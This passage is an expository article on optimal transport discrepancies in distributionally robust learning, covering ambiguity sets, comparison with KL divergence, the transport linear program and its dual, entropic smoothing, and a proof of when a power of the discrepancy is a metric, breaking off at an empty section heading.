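# Optimal transport discrepancy in distributionally robust learning, and when it is a metric

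## Learning under distribution shift and the distributions it guards against

Distributionally robust learning methods train a model to do well on a set of data distributions, rather than only on the one that produced its training data. The set usually contains every distribution within some distance of the training data. One way to measure this distance is the optimal transport discrepancy, which is the least cost of turning one distribution into the other, given the cost of moving a unit of probability from one point to another.

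### Fitting the training sample

A model has adjustable parameters θ. A data point z might be a photograph with its correct label, or a house with its sale price. The loss function ℓ(θ, z) measures how badly the model does on z; for a price prediction, it could be the squared error. If data come from a distribution P, we want a small expected loss E_P[ℓ(θ, Z)], the average loss over data points Z drawn from P.

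The learner does not know P and has only a sample of n points. The empirical distribution puts probability 1/n on each of these points. Empirical risk minimisation chooses θ to minimise the expected loss under this distribution, which is the average of the n training losses.

Minimizing the average training loss can go wrong even when the data distribution stays the same after training. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019) explain why in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*. For any θ fixed in advance, the average training loss is an unbiased estimate of the true expected loss. But the learner picks the θ with the lowest average loss on the sample. Because that choice can adapt to the noise in each sample, the minimum training loss is, in expectation, no higher than the minimum true expected loss. The true expected loss of the chosen θ can't be lower than that minimum,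 so its training loss is too optimistic on average. Decision analysts call this gap the optimizer's curse, and machine learning researchers call it overfitting.

More data reduces overfitting but doesn't help with distribution shift, where the model is applied to data from a different distribution than the one that generated the sample. This happens when a second hospital adopts a model that the first one trained on its own patients, or when a spammer rewrites messages to get past a filter. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, distinguish both problems from data contamination, where errors enter the sample before the learner sees it. The learner can hope to undo contamination because it has already happened, and classical robust statistics tends to read the data optimistically. A shift comes after the learner has committed to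 θ, so the learner plans for the worst case.

### The robust problem as a game

The robust learner solves

min_θ sup_{P ∈ A} E_P[ℓ(θ, Z)]

where A is the ambiguity set, the set of distributions the learner wants protection against. The inner part takes a fixed θ and finds the largest expected loss that any distribution in A can produce (a supremum, because sometimes no single distribution attains it). The outer part picks the θ for which that worst case is smallest.

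This can be read as a zero-sum game in which the learner chooses θ, and a fictitious adversary, often called "nature" in this literature, then picks the distribution in A that maximizes the expected loss. The adversary is a device for getting a guarantee and doesn't imply that the real world is malicious. If the distribution that the model meets in use belongs to A, the model's expected loss can't exceed the worst-case value. There is no guarantee for distributions outside A, so a great deal depends on what A contains.

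Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019) point out in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the two extremes are both familiar problems. If A holds only the true distribution, the robust problem is ordinary optimisation of an expected value. If A holds every distribution on the possible data points, only the worst data point matters. The second extreme is usually too cautious to be useful. For example, if prices have no upper limit, the worst-case squared error of a price model can be infinite for every θ, which leaves no basis for choosing one θ over another.

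Early work defined sets between these extremes by the moments of the distributions in them. In 1958, Herbert Scarf studied the newsvendor problem of how much stock to order when the seller knows only the mean and variance of demand. Very different distributions can share a mean and a variance. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that moment sets therefore always include implausible distributions, even ones that ample data could rule out. In Scarf's problem, demand takes only two values in the worst case, and an order chosen for that case does poorly under more likely distributions.

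The alternative is a ball:

A = {P : D(P, P̂) ≤ r}

P̂ is the nominal distribution at the centre of the set, usually the empirical distribution of the sample. D measures the discrepancy between two distributions, and the radius r is the largest discrepancy from P̂ that the set allows. If D is zero only between identical distributions, the robust problem reduces to empirical risk minimisation at r = 0. A larger r protects against more distributions but makes the solution more conservative.

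In the game, the radius r limits how much the adversary can perturb the distribution, and the discrepancy D determines the type of perturbation. Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2017) describe the two roles similarly in *Data-driven Optimal Transport Cost Selection for Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Two balls with the same centre but different discrepancies can contain very different distributions, and adjusting r will not turn one ball into the other, because D determines the shape.

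### Reweighting points and moving them

The best-known rival to transport is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For distributions on a countable set of points it is

KL(P, P̂) = Σ P(z) log( P(z) / P̂(z) )

with natural logarithms, and it is infinite if P puts any probability on a point where P̂ puts none. The order of the arguments matters, and here the nominal distribution comes second.

Suppose P̂ puts all its probability on 0, and P puts all of its probability on 0.01. The two are almost the same for any practical purpose, but KL(P, P̂) is infinite because P has probability 1 at a point where P̂ has probability 0. It would also be infinite if P put all its probability on 1,000, since the formula doesn't depend on the distance between points. If the transport discrepancy weights each unit of probability by the distance it moves, it is 0.01 in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

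The empirical distribution puts probability only on the n observed points, so a Kullback-Leibler ball of any finite radius around it contains only distributions on those points. The adversary can therefore only reweight the training examples. The ball stops growing once its radius r reaches log n, about 6.9 for a thousand distinct examples, because it then contains every possible reweighting, including the one that puts all the weight on the worst training example.

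Reversing the arguments gives a different set. KL(P̂, P) can stay finite when P puts probability on new points, provided that P also keeps some on every observed point. The flaw here is that the divergence depends on how much probability leaves the sample but not on how far it moves. To compare all three measures, let P̂ put half its probability at 0 and half at 50, with transport again measured by the distance moved.

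| New distribution P | KL(P, P̂) | KL(P̂, P) | Transport discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% at 0, 40% at 50 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 5 |
| Both points shifted up by 0.01 | infinite | infinite | 0.01 |
| 5% of the probability, taken evenly from both points, sent to 1,000 | infinite | 0.05 | 48.75 |

If the 5% probability in the last row were moved to one million instead, the reversed divergence would still be 0.05, while the transport discrepancy would be about 50,000.

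Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, show the same defect with photographs. Their decision maker has a low-contrast copy of an image and wants a ball around the copy's histogram of grey levels (0 to 255) that includes the true image. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the copy is 5.05 for the true image and only 2.33 for a version so dark that most of the detail has gone, so any ball large enough to include the true image also includes the dark one. The transport discrepancy, based on the difference in grey level, places the true image closer to the copy, at 30.7 compared with 84.0 for the dark image. Three hand-picked images can't show how often this happens in practice, but the cause is general. The divergence compares the two histograms one grey level at a time and ignores which levels are close to each other.

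Reweighting is still useful when only the proportions of groups change. In the first row of the table, a modest change in the mix of two groups gives a Kullback-Leibler divergence close to zero but a large transport discrepancy, because probability has to move all the way from one group to the other. Suppose a model is trained on adults and children from one hospital and then used at another that sees more children. If the children in the sample are typical, the training data already contain all the relevant cases, and only their proportions are wrong. A reweighting adversary tests exactly this kind of shift. A transport ball with a small radius may exclude it, while including many small movements that will never occur.

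Transport balls suit shifts in which new inputs differ from anything in the sample, such as images that come from a recalibrated scanner or have been deliberately altered. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues argue that a Kullback-Leibler ball around the sample leaves out "black swans", damaging outcomes that no training example resembles, whereas a transport ball lets a little probability move to any possible data point. This holds when the transport cost between any two points is finite, as it is for distance, but a learner can also forbid certain moves by making their cost infinite.

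Real shifts often reweight data points and move them at the same time. Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory*, observe that researchers have traditionally treated the two mechanisms as separate, each for its own kind of phenomenon. Their framework gives every data point a weight, keeps the average weight at one, and assigns a transport cost to changing either the point or its weight, so it can allow for both mechanisms. Setting these costs still requires some idea of which shifts are likely.

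### What makes a distance a metric

A measure of distance is a metric if it is finite and never negative, is zero only between identical objects, is the same in both directions, and satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour through a third object is never shorter than the direct route. Straight-line distance on a map is a metric. For example, the distance between (0, 0) and (3, 4) is 5 in either direction, and the route through (3, 0) has length 3 + 4 = 7.

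In robust learning, the word "metric" can apply at two levels. There may be a metric d between data points, and the discrepancy D between distributions may or may not be a metric.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is not a metric, because it is asymmetric and violates the triangle inequality. For distributions on two outcomes, the divergence of a 90/10 split from a 50/50 split is 0.37, while the divergence of the 50/50 split from the 90/10 split is 0.51. Going from 90/10 to 50/50 through 75/25 gives 0.07 + 0.13 = 0.20, which is less than the direct divergence of 0.37.

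Requiring the discrepancy to be a metric does not solve the problem of the two point masses, because a metric can ignore how close data points are. The total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event, satisfies every axiom of a metric, yet it equals 1 both between point masses at 0 and 0.01 and between point masses at 0 and 1,000. A discrepancy can also reflect closeness without being a metric. For example, a transport cost that doubles for upward moves is still small for short moves, but the resulting discrepancy is no longer symmetric.

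### Where transport balls came from

Gaspard Monge posed the transport problem in 1781, and people still usually picture it as reshaping one pile of earth into another with the least effort. Leonid Kantorovich gave it its modern form in 1942, around the time linear programming was taking shape.

The use of optimal transport to define ambiguity sets is comparatively recent. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann credit the first study to Pflug and Wozabal, who wanted to choose investments without trusting a single probability model of returns. In *Ambiguity in Portfolio Selection* (2007), they took the worst case over a "confidence set" of distributions around a reference model, and solved the problem through a succession of linear programs when the number of possible outcomes was finite. Wozabal continued this work in *A Framework for Optimization under Ambiguity* (2008), using what he called Kantorovich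 balls. These led to infinite-dimensional problems that no computer could solve directly, so he rewrote them as finite ones, but those were non-convex, which generally makes it hard to be sure of having found the best solution. In 2018 Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, and separately Zhao and Guan, showed that many such problems can be rewritten exactly as finite convex programs, which standard solvers can handle.

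## The optimal transport discrepancy as a linear program

The comparisons so far weighted each move of probability by its length, but almost any other weighting can be used. A transport cost function c gives the cost c(z, ẑ) of moving one unit of probability from the point ẑ to the point z. Kuhn and colleagues require c to be nonnegative (it may be infinite), zero when z = ẑ, and lower semicontinuous. Lower semicontinuity is a weak form of continuity that lets c drop suddenly at a particular pair of points but not jump up there. The cost of moving probability from ẑ to z may differ from the cost of moving it back.

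### Couplings and their cost

A plan for turning P̂ into P specifies how much probability moves from each origin to each destination. A coupling γ represents such a plan as a joint distribution of two random data points, Z and Ẑ, whose separate distributions, called the marginals of γ, are P and P̂ respectively. Given Ẑ = ẑ, the conditional distribution of Z describes how the plan divides the probability at ẑ among destinations. The total cost of the plan is the expected cost of a move, E_γ[c(Z, Ẑ)].

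The optimal transport discrepancy is the lowest total cost over all couplings:

OT_c(P, P̂) = inf_{γ ∈ Γ(P, P̂)} E_γ[c(Z, Ẑ)]

Here Γ(P, P̂) is the set of all couplings of P and P̂. It is never empty, because drawing Z and Ẑ independently gives a coupling. This independent coupling is usually not an optimal transport plan, since it sends some probability from every origin to every destination.

Because c(z, z) = 0, a transport plan that leaves all mass in place has zero cost. Hence OT_c(P̂, P̂) = 0, and every ball around P̂ contains P̂. If c(z, z) were positive, a ball with a small radius could exclude its own centre.

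An infinite cost forbids a move, because any plan that sends positive probability that way has an infinite total cost. Blanchet and colleagues use this to keep labels fixed. Their data points are pairs of features and a label, and their cost is a squared distance between the features when the labels agree and infinite when they differ. In spam filtering, for example, an adversary can change the wording of an email but can't turn spam into legitimate mail. So if 30% of the training emails are spam, then 30% are spam under every distribution in the ball, however large the radius.

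Lower semicontinuity guarantees that some coupling attains the infimum. Without it, there may be no such coupling. For example, let P̂ be uniform between 0 and 1 and let P be uniform between 2 and 3. Suppose that a move of exactly 2 costs 1, and that any other move from the first interval to the second costs the difference between its length and 2. Shifting all the mass by 2 then costs 1. Shifting it by 2.01 instead, and moving the last hundredth, which would overshoot, to the start of the target interval, costs only about 0.02 in total. Shifts closer to 2, but not equal to it, bring the total arbitrarily close to zero. The infimum is therefore zero, but no coupling attains it because every move has a positive cost.

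Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, proves that an optimal coupling exists whenever the cost is lower semicontinuous on a complete separable metric space, such as Euclidean space, even if some costs are infinite. The fixed marginals stop probability from escaping to infinity, so any sequence of couplings whose total costs approach the infimum has a subsequence that converges to another valid coupling. Lower semicontinuity ensures that the total cost of this limit is no greater than the infimum, so the limit is optimal. The optimal coupling may not be unique, as Gozlan and Léonard (2010) note in *Transport Inequalities. A Survey*.

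### The program for finitely many points

Suppose that P̂ puts probabilities p̂_1, …, p̂_n on the points ẑ_1, …, ẑ_n, and P puts probabilities p_1, …, p_m on z_1, …, z_m. Let γ_ij be the amount of probability that goes from ẑ_j to z_i. The discrepancy is the optimal value of this program:

minimise Σ_i Σ_j c(z_i, ẑ_j) γ_ij

subject to

- Σ_j γ_ij = p_i for every i (each destination receives what P requires)
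- Σ_i γ_ij = p̂_j for every j (each origin gives up what P̂ has there)
- γ_ij ≥ 0 for every i and j

If the amounts are arranged in a table, the constraints fix its row and column sums. If an entry has infinite cost, the solver sets it to zero. If no valid plan remains, the discrepancy is infinite.

The program is linear because its only unknowns, the amounts γ_ij, enter the objective and the constraints only through sums with fixed coefficients. The probabilities are fixed, and the costs c(z_i, ẑ_j) are known before the optimisation starts, whether they come from distances, squared distances or a table written by hand. The program therefore remains linear even if the two distributions are irregular or the cost function is nonlinear.

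The problem is still a linear program when the distributions have densities or infinitely many points, but it has infinitely many variables and constraints. The unknown is the coupling γ. For every set A, γ must give the event Z ∈ A probability P(A) and the event Ẑ ∈ A probability P̂(A). These constraints are linear in γ, and so is the cost, because mixing two couplings mixes their costs in the same proportions.

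Linearity depends on letting a plan split the probability at a point. Monge's original problem requires all the probability at an origin to go to a single destination. This can be impossible, since one origin can't fill two destinations without splitting. Even when it is possible, the search is over a discrete set of assignments, which can be very large. Peyré and Cuturi (2018), in *Computational Optimal Transport*, note that there are more than 10^100 ways to match seventy points with seventy others. Kantorovich's version allows splitting, which replaces this search with a convex problem. When each distribution puts probability 1/n on each of n points, splitting doesn't lower the minimum transport cost, because some optimal plan is a one-to-one matching.

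Optimal plans can also be sparse. Peyré shows that at least one uses no more than n + m − 1 routes. For two samples of a thousand points each, that is at most 1,999 of the million possible routes.

### An example with three points

Suppose the possible data points are 0, 1 and 3. The nominal distribution P̂ puts probability 1/2 on each of 0 and 1, and P puts 1/2 on each of 1 and 3. If a plan moves probability t from 0 to 3, the row and column sums determine the rest of the plan. It must move 1/2 − t from 0 to 1, move 1/2 − t from 1 to 3, and leave probability t at the point 1. The valid plans therefore form a line segment, with t running from 0 to 1/2.

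The direct plan, at one end of the range of t, moves the half at 0 to 3 and leaves the half at 1 in place. The chain, at the other end, moves the half at 1 to 3 and the half at 0 to 1. The total cost is linear in t, so one of these two plans is always optimal.

| Price of a move | Direct plan | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 3/2 = 1.5 | (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 |
| Squared distance | 9/2 = 4.5 | (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 |
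| Square root of distance | √3/2 ≈ 0.87 | (1 + √2)/2 ≈ 1.21 |

When the cost function is the distance, the two plans have the same total cost, as does every weighted average of them. Squaring the distance raises the cost of long moves disproportionately, so two short moves have a lower total cost than one long move. Taking the square root has the opposite effect, so the optimal plan makes one long move and leaves the rest of the mass in place.

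Peyré shows that if the unit cost on the line is a convex function of the displacement, filling the destinations from left to right, taking probability from the origins in the same order, is optimal. The result for squared distance is a special case. If two moves in a plan cross, so that the left origin supplies the right destination and the right origin supplies the left one, uncrossing them never raises the total cost. A computer can therefore solve these one-dimensional problems by sorting the points and going through them once.

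The choice of plan affects which distributions belong to the ambiguity set. Suppose the discrepancy uses squared distance and the radius r = 3 bounds the discrepancy itself. The direct plan gives 4.5, so someone who considers only that plan would wrongly conclude that P is outside the ball. P is inside, because the chain gives 2.5. One plan with a total of at most r is enough to show that a distribution belongs to the ball, but showing that it lies outside requires ruling out every plan.

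### Buying and selling prices

The dual of the linear program gives lower bounds that hold for every plan at once. To derive it, attach a number f_i to each destination and g_j to each origin, and add two terms to the cost of a plan:

Σ_i f_i (p_i − Σ_j γ_ij) − Σ_j g_j (p̂_j − Σ_i γ_ij)

Both terms vanish if the row and column sums are right. If any of them is wrong, some choice of f and g makes the total as large as one likes. The discrepancy is therefore the minimum, over all non-negative amounts γ_ij, of the maximum of this total over f and g. For a finite linear program, the minimum and maximum can change places. Collecting the terms that contain γ_ij gives

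max_{f, g} { Σ_i f_i p_i − Σ_j g_j p̂_j + min_{γ ≥ 0} Σ_i Σ_j (c(z_i, ẑ_j) − f_i + g_j) γ_ij }

If f_i − g_j exceeds the cost on some route, sending ever more probability along that route drives the inner minimum to minus infinity. Otherwise the minimum is zero. The maximisation therefore considers only values of f and g that keep within the costs, which gives the Kantorovich dual:

maximise Σ_i f_i p_i − Σ_j g_j p̂_j, subject to f_i − g_j ≤ c(z_i, ẑ_j) for every i and j

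Kuhn and colleagues interpret this as the problem of an outside carrier, who buys probability at each origin ẑ for g(ẑ) per unit and sells it at each destination z for f(z). The owner could instead move the probability at cost c(z, ẑ), and will refuse the carrier's offer if f(z) − g(ẑ) exceeds that cost on any route. The carrier maximizes profit within that limit. Only differences in price matter, since adding the same amount to every f and g leaves the profit unchanged. Prices can also be negative, and when g(ẑ) is negative, the owner pays the carrier to take the probability away.

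The carrier's profit can't exceed the cost of the owner's cheapest plan. On every route the price difference is at most the cost, so adding up the differences over any valid plan gives a profit no larger than that plan's cost. With the best prices, the profit equals the cost of the cheapest plan.

In the three-point example with squared cost, suppose the carrier sets g(0) = −1, g(1) = 0, f(1) = 0 and f(3) = 4.

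| Route | Selling price minus buying price | Cost of the move | Amount in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 − (−1) = 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0 to 3 | 4 − (−1) = 5 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 to 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 3 | 4 − 0 = 4 | 4 | 1/2 |

No price difference exceeds the cost, so the owner has no reason to refuse. The carrier earns (0 + 4)/2 from sales and spends (−1 + 0)/2 on purchases, for a profit of 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, which equals the cost of the chain. No plan can cost less than 2.5, so we know the chain is optimal without examining the other plans. P is therefore outside every discrepancy ball around P̂ with radius below 2.5.

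An optimal plan moves probability only along routes where the price difference equals the cost. In the table, the price difference on the route from 0 to 3 is 4 less than the cost, so no optimal plan uses that route, and the chain is the only solution. When the cost of a move is the distance, the carrier can set each price equal to the point's position, so g(0) = 0, g(1) = f(1) = 1 and f(3) = 3. The price difference then equals the cost on all four routes, so every plan has the same total cost, 1.5.

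Given the buying prices, the best selling prices follow at once. The carrier charges as much as the constraints allow, which is

f(z) = min_ẑ { g(ẑ) + c(z, ẑ) }

In the example, f(3) = min(−1 + 9, 0 + 4) = 4. The other list of dual variables determines f in this way, so the dual can be written with that list alone. This substitution, called the c-transform, also works for general distributions, with an infimum in place of the minimum.

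For general distributions, the sums in the dual become the expectations E_P[f(Z)] and E_P̂[g(Ẑ)]. The two optimal values still agree, but there may be no pair of price functions that attains the dual value. Gozlan and Léonard also show that, for finite costs and a finite discrepancy, a coupling is optimal exactly when there are price functions whose difference never exceeds the cost and equals it wherever the coupling moves probability.

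### Why transport balls are convex

Mixing plans shows that the discrepancy is jointly convex in its two arguments. Take two pairs of distributions, (P_0, P̂_0) and (P_1, P̂_1), with optimal couplings γ_0 and γ_1. For a weight t between 0 and 1, the mixture (1 − t)γ_0 + tγ_1 is a valid plan between the mixed distributions. Its cost is the same mixture of the two optimal costs, and a better plan may exist, so

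OT_c((1 − t)P_0 + tP_1, (1 − t)P̂_0 + tP̂_1) ≤ (1 − t) OT_c(P_0, P̂_0) + t OT_c(P_1, P̂_1)

If one of the discrepancies on the right is infinite and t is strictly between 0 and 1, the right side is infinite and the inequality holds trivially. The left side can be much smaller than the right. Suppose all the probability moves from 0 to 1 in one pair and from 1 to 0 in the other. Both discrepancies may be large, but in an equal mixture the start and target distributions are the same, and the discrepancy is zero.

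For a fixed nominal distribution P̂, the ball of radius r is convex, because if P_0 and P_1 both have a discrepancy of at most r from P̂, so does every mixture of them. The expected loss E_P[ℓ(θ, Z)] is linear in P, so for a fixed θ the adversary maximises a linear function over a convex set. The proof uses neither symmetry nor the triangle inequality, so it holds for any transport cost function, whether or not the discrepancy is a metric.

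### Solving the program exactly

The network simplex method, a standard exact solver, uses the dual prices to improve a plan step by step. Suppose it starts the three-point example from the direct plan under squared cost. It first sets prices that match the costs on the routes from 0 to 3, 1 to 1 and 0 to 1, which gives g(0) = 0, g(1) = 1, f(1) = 1 and f(3) = 9. On the unused route from 1 to 3, the price difference is 8 but the cost is only 4, so using this route would lower the total cost. Each unit sent from 1 to 3 costs 4 and replaces a unit sent from 0 to 3, which saves 9. The unit left at 0 goes to 1, which costs 1, so the net saving is 4 per unit. At most one half can be rerouted this way, which lowers the total from 4.5 to 2.5. The method then updates the prices to those in the table above, finds no route whose price difference exceeds its cost, and stops.

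This method can take an exponential number of steps on contrived inputs, but Peyré describes it as one of the most effective exact solvers for medium-sized problems. Other algorithms have better worst-case guarantees. If N is the number of points in the larger distribution, an interior-point method takes time of order N^2.5, up to logarithmic factors. That was the best known bound when Taşkesen, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and Kuhn (2021) reviewed the field in *Semi-Discrete Optimal Transport*. More recent algorithms solve network-flow problems in time almost proportional to the number of routes, which suggests a theoretical running time close to N² for transport.

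In practice, memory is often the constraint, because N points on each side give a cost matrix with N² entries. *cuRegOT* (2026), which presents a solver for graphics processors (GPUs), describes exact solution as prohibitive beyond about 10,000 points on each side. That limit is rising, as the methods in *Block Coordinate Descent Network Simplex Methods for Optimal Transport* (Li and Yamashita, 2025) work on a fraction of the variables at a time and still reach an exact optimum, up to tens of times faster than the classical network simplex.

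Xu and Ma (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Bregman Douglas–Rachford Splitting for Discrete Optimal Transport*, solve larger problems by accepting a small error. Their benchmark includes 1,368 problems with 65,536 points on each side, or about 4.3 billion variables, and each fits on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Nobody has fully explained when their iteration converges, and Ma has constructed a small problem on which it fails from a particular starting point. The solver therefore computes admissible dual prices as a check, and stops only when the error in the marginals and the gap between the plan's cost and the carrier's profit are both below a set tolerance.

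### Entropic smoothing

A popular alternative is to solve a slightly different problem. Entropic smoothing adds a term that rewards spreading probability over many routes:

minimise Σ_i Σ_j c(z_i, ẑ_j) γ_ij + ε Σ_i Σ_j γ_ij (log γ_ij − 1)

under the same constraints, where ε > 0 sets the amount of smoothing. The solution is unique and has a simple form, γ_ij = a_i exp(−c(z_i, ẑ_j)/ε) b_j for some positive numbers a_i and b_j. Sinkhorn's algorithm finds them by starting from the table of exponentials, rescaling its rows to have the sums p_i, then its columns to have the sums p̂_j, and repeating. GPUs can do these operations in parallel, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

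The smoothed plan puts some probability on every route with finite cost, whereas an exact optimum can leave most routes empty. In the three-point example with squared cost and ε = 1, the smoothed plan sends about 0.06 of the probability directly from 0 to 3, a route the exact optimum does not use. Its transport cost is 2.74 instead of 2.5. At ε = 0.1, the transport cost exceeds 2.5 by only a few billionths.

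Smoothing also makes the transport cost from P̂ to itself positive. With ε = 1, the smoothed plan exchanges some probability between the points 0 and 1, at a cost of about 0.27. If a learner used this cost in place of the exact discrepancy, a ball of radius 0.2 around P̂ would not contain P̂.

A small ε reduces these errors but makes the calculation harder. At ε = 0.01, the starting entry for the route from 0 to 3 is e^(−900), which ordinary double-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. Working with logarithms avoids this problem, but convergence remains slow. *Robust Sublinear Convergence Rates for Iterative Bregman Projections* (2026) confirms a known bound, on the order of N² C² log N / δ², for the number of operations Sinkhorn needs to get within δ of the exact transport cost, where C is the largest cost. Halving the allowed error δ quadruples this bound.

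The factor C² can be very large in robust learning, where a user may imitate a forbidden move by giving it a huge finite cost. *Dimension-Free Sinkhorn for Optimal Transport* (He, 2026) shows that such bounds can be far too pessimistic for a fixed ε. For example, the number of iterations needed to match the marginals does not depend on the largest cost if every origin and every destination has moderate costs to clearly more than half of the probability on the other side. A rule against changing labels fails this condition when there are two equally common labels, because each point then has moderate costs to only half of the probability on the other side. But since no probability crosses between labels, the problem can easily be split into a separate program for each label, which removes the huge costs.

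### When one distribution has too many points

All these running times depend on the number of points, which can be enormous even for a distribution with a short description. For example, K independent coin flips have 2^K possible outcomes, more than a million for K = 20. *Discrete Optimal Transport with Independent Marginals is #P-Hard* (Taşkesen, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, 2022) proves that computing the Wasserstein distance from such a distribution to one with only two points is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of difficult combinatorial problems. Approximating the distance is also hard. The 2021 paper has a similar result for the uniform distribution on a high-dimensional cube.

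These results limit what anyone can compute about a particular P, but they are less of an obstacle to robust learning, because the learner needs the largest expected loss over the ball, not the discrepancy of any one distribution in it. Duality reduces finding that loss to a separate maximisation at each training point.

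## When a power of the discrepancy is a metric

The linear program, its dual and the convexity of transport balls work for any transport cost function c. A metric needs more. In their paper on learning the cost from data, Blanchet and colleagues set three further conditions:

- c(x, y) = 0 only if x = y.
- c(x, y) = c(y, x) for all x and y.
- For some number ρ (rho) of at least 1, c^(1/ρ) obeys the triangle inequality, so c(x, z)^(1/ρ) ≤ c(x, y)^(1/ρ) + c(y, z)^(1/ρ) for all x, y and z.

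If all three hold, then OT_c^(1/ρ), the discrepancy raised to the power 1/ρ, is a metric wherever it is finite.

In other words, the conditions require d = c^(1/ρ) to be a metric on data points, except that it may take infinite values. Since c = d^ρ, the metric that the theorem gives on distributions is the Wasserstein distance of order ρ. For example, squared Euclidean distance meets the conditions with ρ = 2, because its square root is Euclidean distance.

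Blanchet and colleagues refer to a textbook for the proof. Going through it makes it easy to see what goes wrong without each condition, because each one is used at a different step.

### Symmetry and identity

Reversing any plan that turns P into Q, so that whatever went from x to y goes from y to x, gives a plan that turns Q into P. The two plans have the same total cost because c is symmetric. The same total costs are therefore possible in both directions, so the minimum costs are equal. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) gives this argument for finite sets, where reversing a plan swaps the rows and columns of its table.

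We already know that the discrepancy of P from itself is zero. For the converse, suppose that OT_c(P, Q) = 0. An optimal coupling exists because c is lower semicontinuous, so there are random points X and Y, with distributions P and Q, such that E[c(X, Y)] = 0. Since c is non-negative, c(X, Y) = 0 with probability 1. Since c is zero only when its arguments coincide, X = Y with probability 1, and hence P = Q.

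This step needs an optimal coupling, not just couplings whose costs approach zero. In the earlier example of two intervals, the cost isn't lower semicontinuous and no optimal coupling exists. The discrepancy between two different distributions is zero there, even though every move has a positive cost.

### Gluing two plans

The triangle inequality is harder. For any three distributions P, Q and R, we want

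OT_c(R, P)^(1/ρ) ≤ OT_c(R, Q)^(1/ρ) + OT_c(Q, P)^(1/ρ)

The right side contains the costs of turning P into Q and then Q into R. To bound the left side, we need a plan from P to R, which we can try to build by carrying out the two optimal plans one after the other. But if probability arrives at a point of Q from several origins and leaves for several destinations, the two plans don't determine which origins' probability goes to which destinations.

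Gluing settles this by treating all arrivals alike. Suppose the distributions live on a finite list of points. Let α_ij be the amount that the first plan moves from point i to point j, β_jk the amount that the second plan moves from j to k, and q_j the probability of j under Q. The amount that takes the whole route from i through j to k is

σ_ijk = α_ij β_jk / q_j

or zero if q_j = 0. The second plan sends the fraction β_jk / q_j of everything at j to k, and the formula applies that same fraction to each arrival. Adding up σ_ijk over k gives back α_ij, and adding it up over i gives back β_jk, so both original plans survive intact inside the longer routes. Adding it up over the middle points j gives a plan from P to R. Peyré and Cuturi write this plan as a product of three matrices, α diag(1/q) β.

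For a numerical case, take the points 0, 1 and 3 again, with squared distance as the cost. P puts 1/2 on each of 0 and 1, Q puts 1/4 on 0 and 3/4 on 1, and R puts 1/2 on each of 1 and 3. The optimal plan from P to Q moves 1/4 from 0 to 1, at a cost of 1/4. The optimal plan from Q to R moves 1/4 from 0 to 1 and 1/2 from 1 to 3, at a cost of 1/4 + 2 = 9/4. Gluing them gives five routes:

| Route | Calculation | Amount |
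|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0 to 1 | (1/4 × 1/4) / (1/4) | 1/4 |
| 0 to 1 to 1 | (1/4 × 1/4) / (3/4) | 1/12 |
| 0 to 1 to 3 | (1/4 × 1/2) / (3/4) | 1/6 |
| 1 to 1 to 1 | (1/2 × 1/4) / (3/4) | 1/6 |
| 1 to 1 to 3 | (1/2 × 1/2) / (3/4) | 1/3 |

If we ignore the middle stops, this plan moves 1/3 from 0 to 1, 1/6 from 0 to 3 and 1/3 from 1 to 3, and it leaves 1/6 at 1. Its cost is 1/3 + 9/6 + 4/3 = 19/6, or about 3.17. The best plan from P to R costs 2.5, as we saw earlier. A glued plan doesn't have to be optimal, because the proof only uses its cost as an upper bound on the optimal cost.

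The glued plan's cost, 3.17, also exceeds the sum of the two stage costs, 1/4 + 9/4 = 2.5. Its square root, about 1.78, is less than the sum of the square roots of the stage costs, 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.

### Minkowski's inequality

The general reason is Minkowski's inequality, which states that for non-negative random variables A and B and any ρ ≥ 1,

(E[(A + B)^ρ])^(1/ρ) ≤ (E[A^ρ])^(1/ρ) + (E[B^ρ])^(1/ρ)

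To prove it, let a and b be the two terms on the right. If either is infinite or zero there is nothing to prove, so take both to be finite and positive. Then (A + B)/(a + b) is a weighted average of A/a and B/b, with weights a/(a + b) and b/(a + b). The function t^ρ is convex when ρ ≥ 1, so its value at an average is at most the average of its values:

((A + B)/(a + b))^ρ ≤ a/(a + b) · (A/a)^ρ + b/(a + b) · (B/b)^ρ

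By the choice of a and b, (A/a)^ρ and (B/b)^ρ both have expectation 1, so the left side has expectation at most 1. Multiplying by (a + b)^ρ and taking the ρ-th root gives the inequality.

Now pick a route at random from the glued plan, with X, Y and Z as its origin, middle stop and destination. Let A = d(X, Y) and B = d(Y, Z) be the lengths of its two legs, measured by d = c^(1/ρ). Then

OT_c(R, P)^(1/ρ) ≤ (E[d(X, Z)^ρ])^(1/ρ) ≤ (E[(A + B)^ρ])^(1/ρ) ≤ (E[A^ρ])^(1/ρ) + (E[B^ρ])^(1/ρ)

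The first inequality holds because the glued plan may not be optimal, the second holds because d satisfies the triangle inequality, and the third is Minkowski's inequality. Gluing preserves both original plans, so the last two terms are OT_c(Q, P)^(1/ρ) and OT_c(R, Q)^(1/ρ), which completes the proof.

It follows that if the discrepancies from P to Q and from Q to R are finite, so is the discrepancy from P to R. All distributions therefore fall into classes, with finite discrepancies inside each class and infinite ones between classes. OT_c^(1/ρ) is a metric on each class. When d is a finite metric, the class that contains the point masses consists of the distributions with a finite moment of order ρ.

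### Spaces where gluing fails

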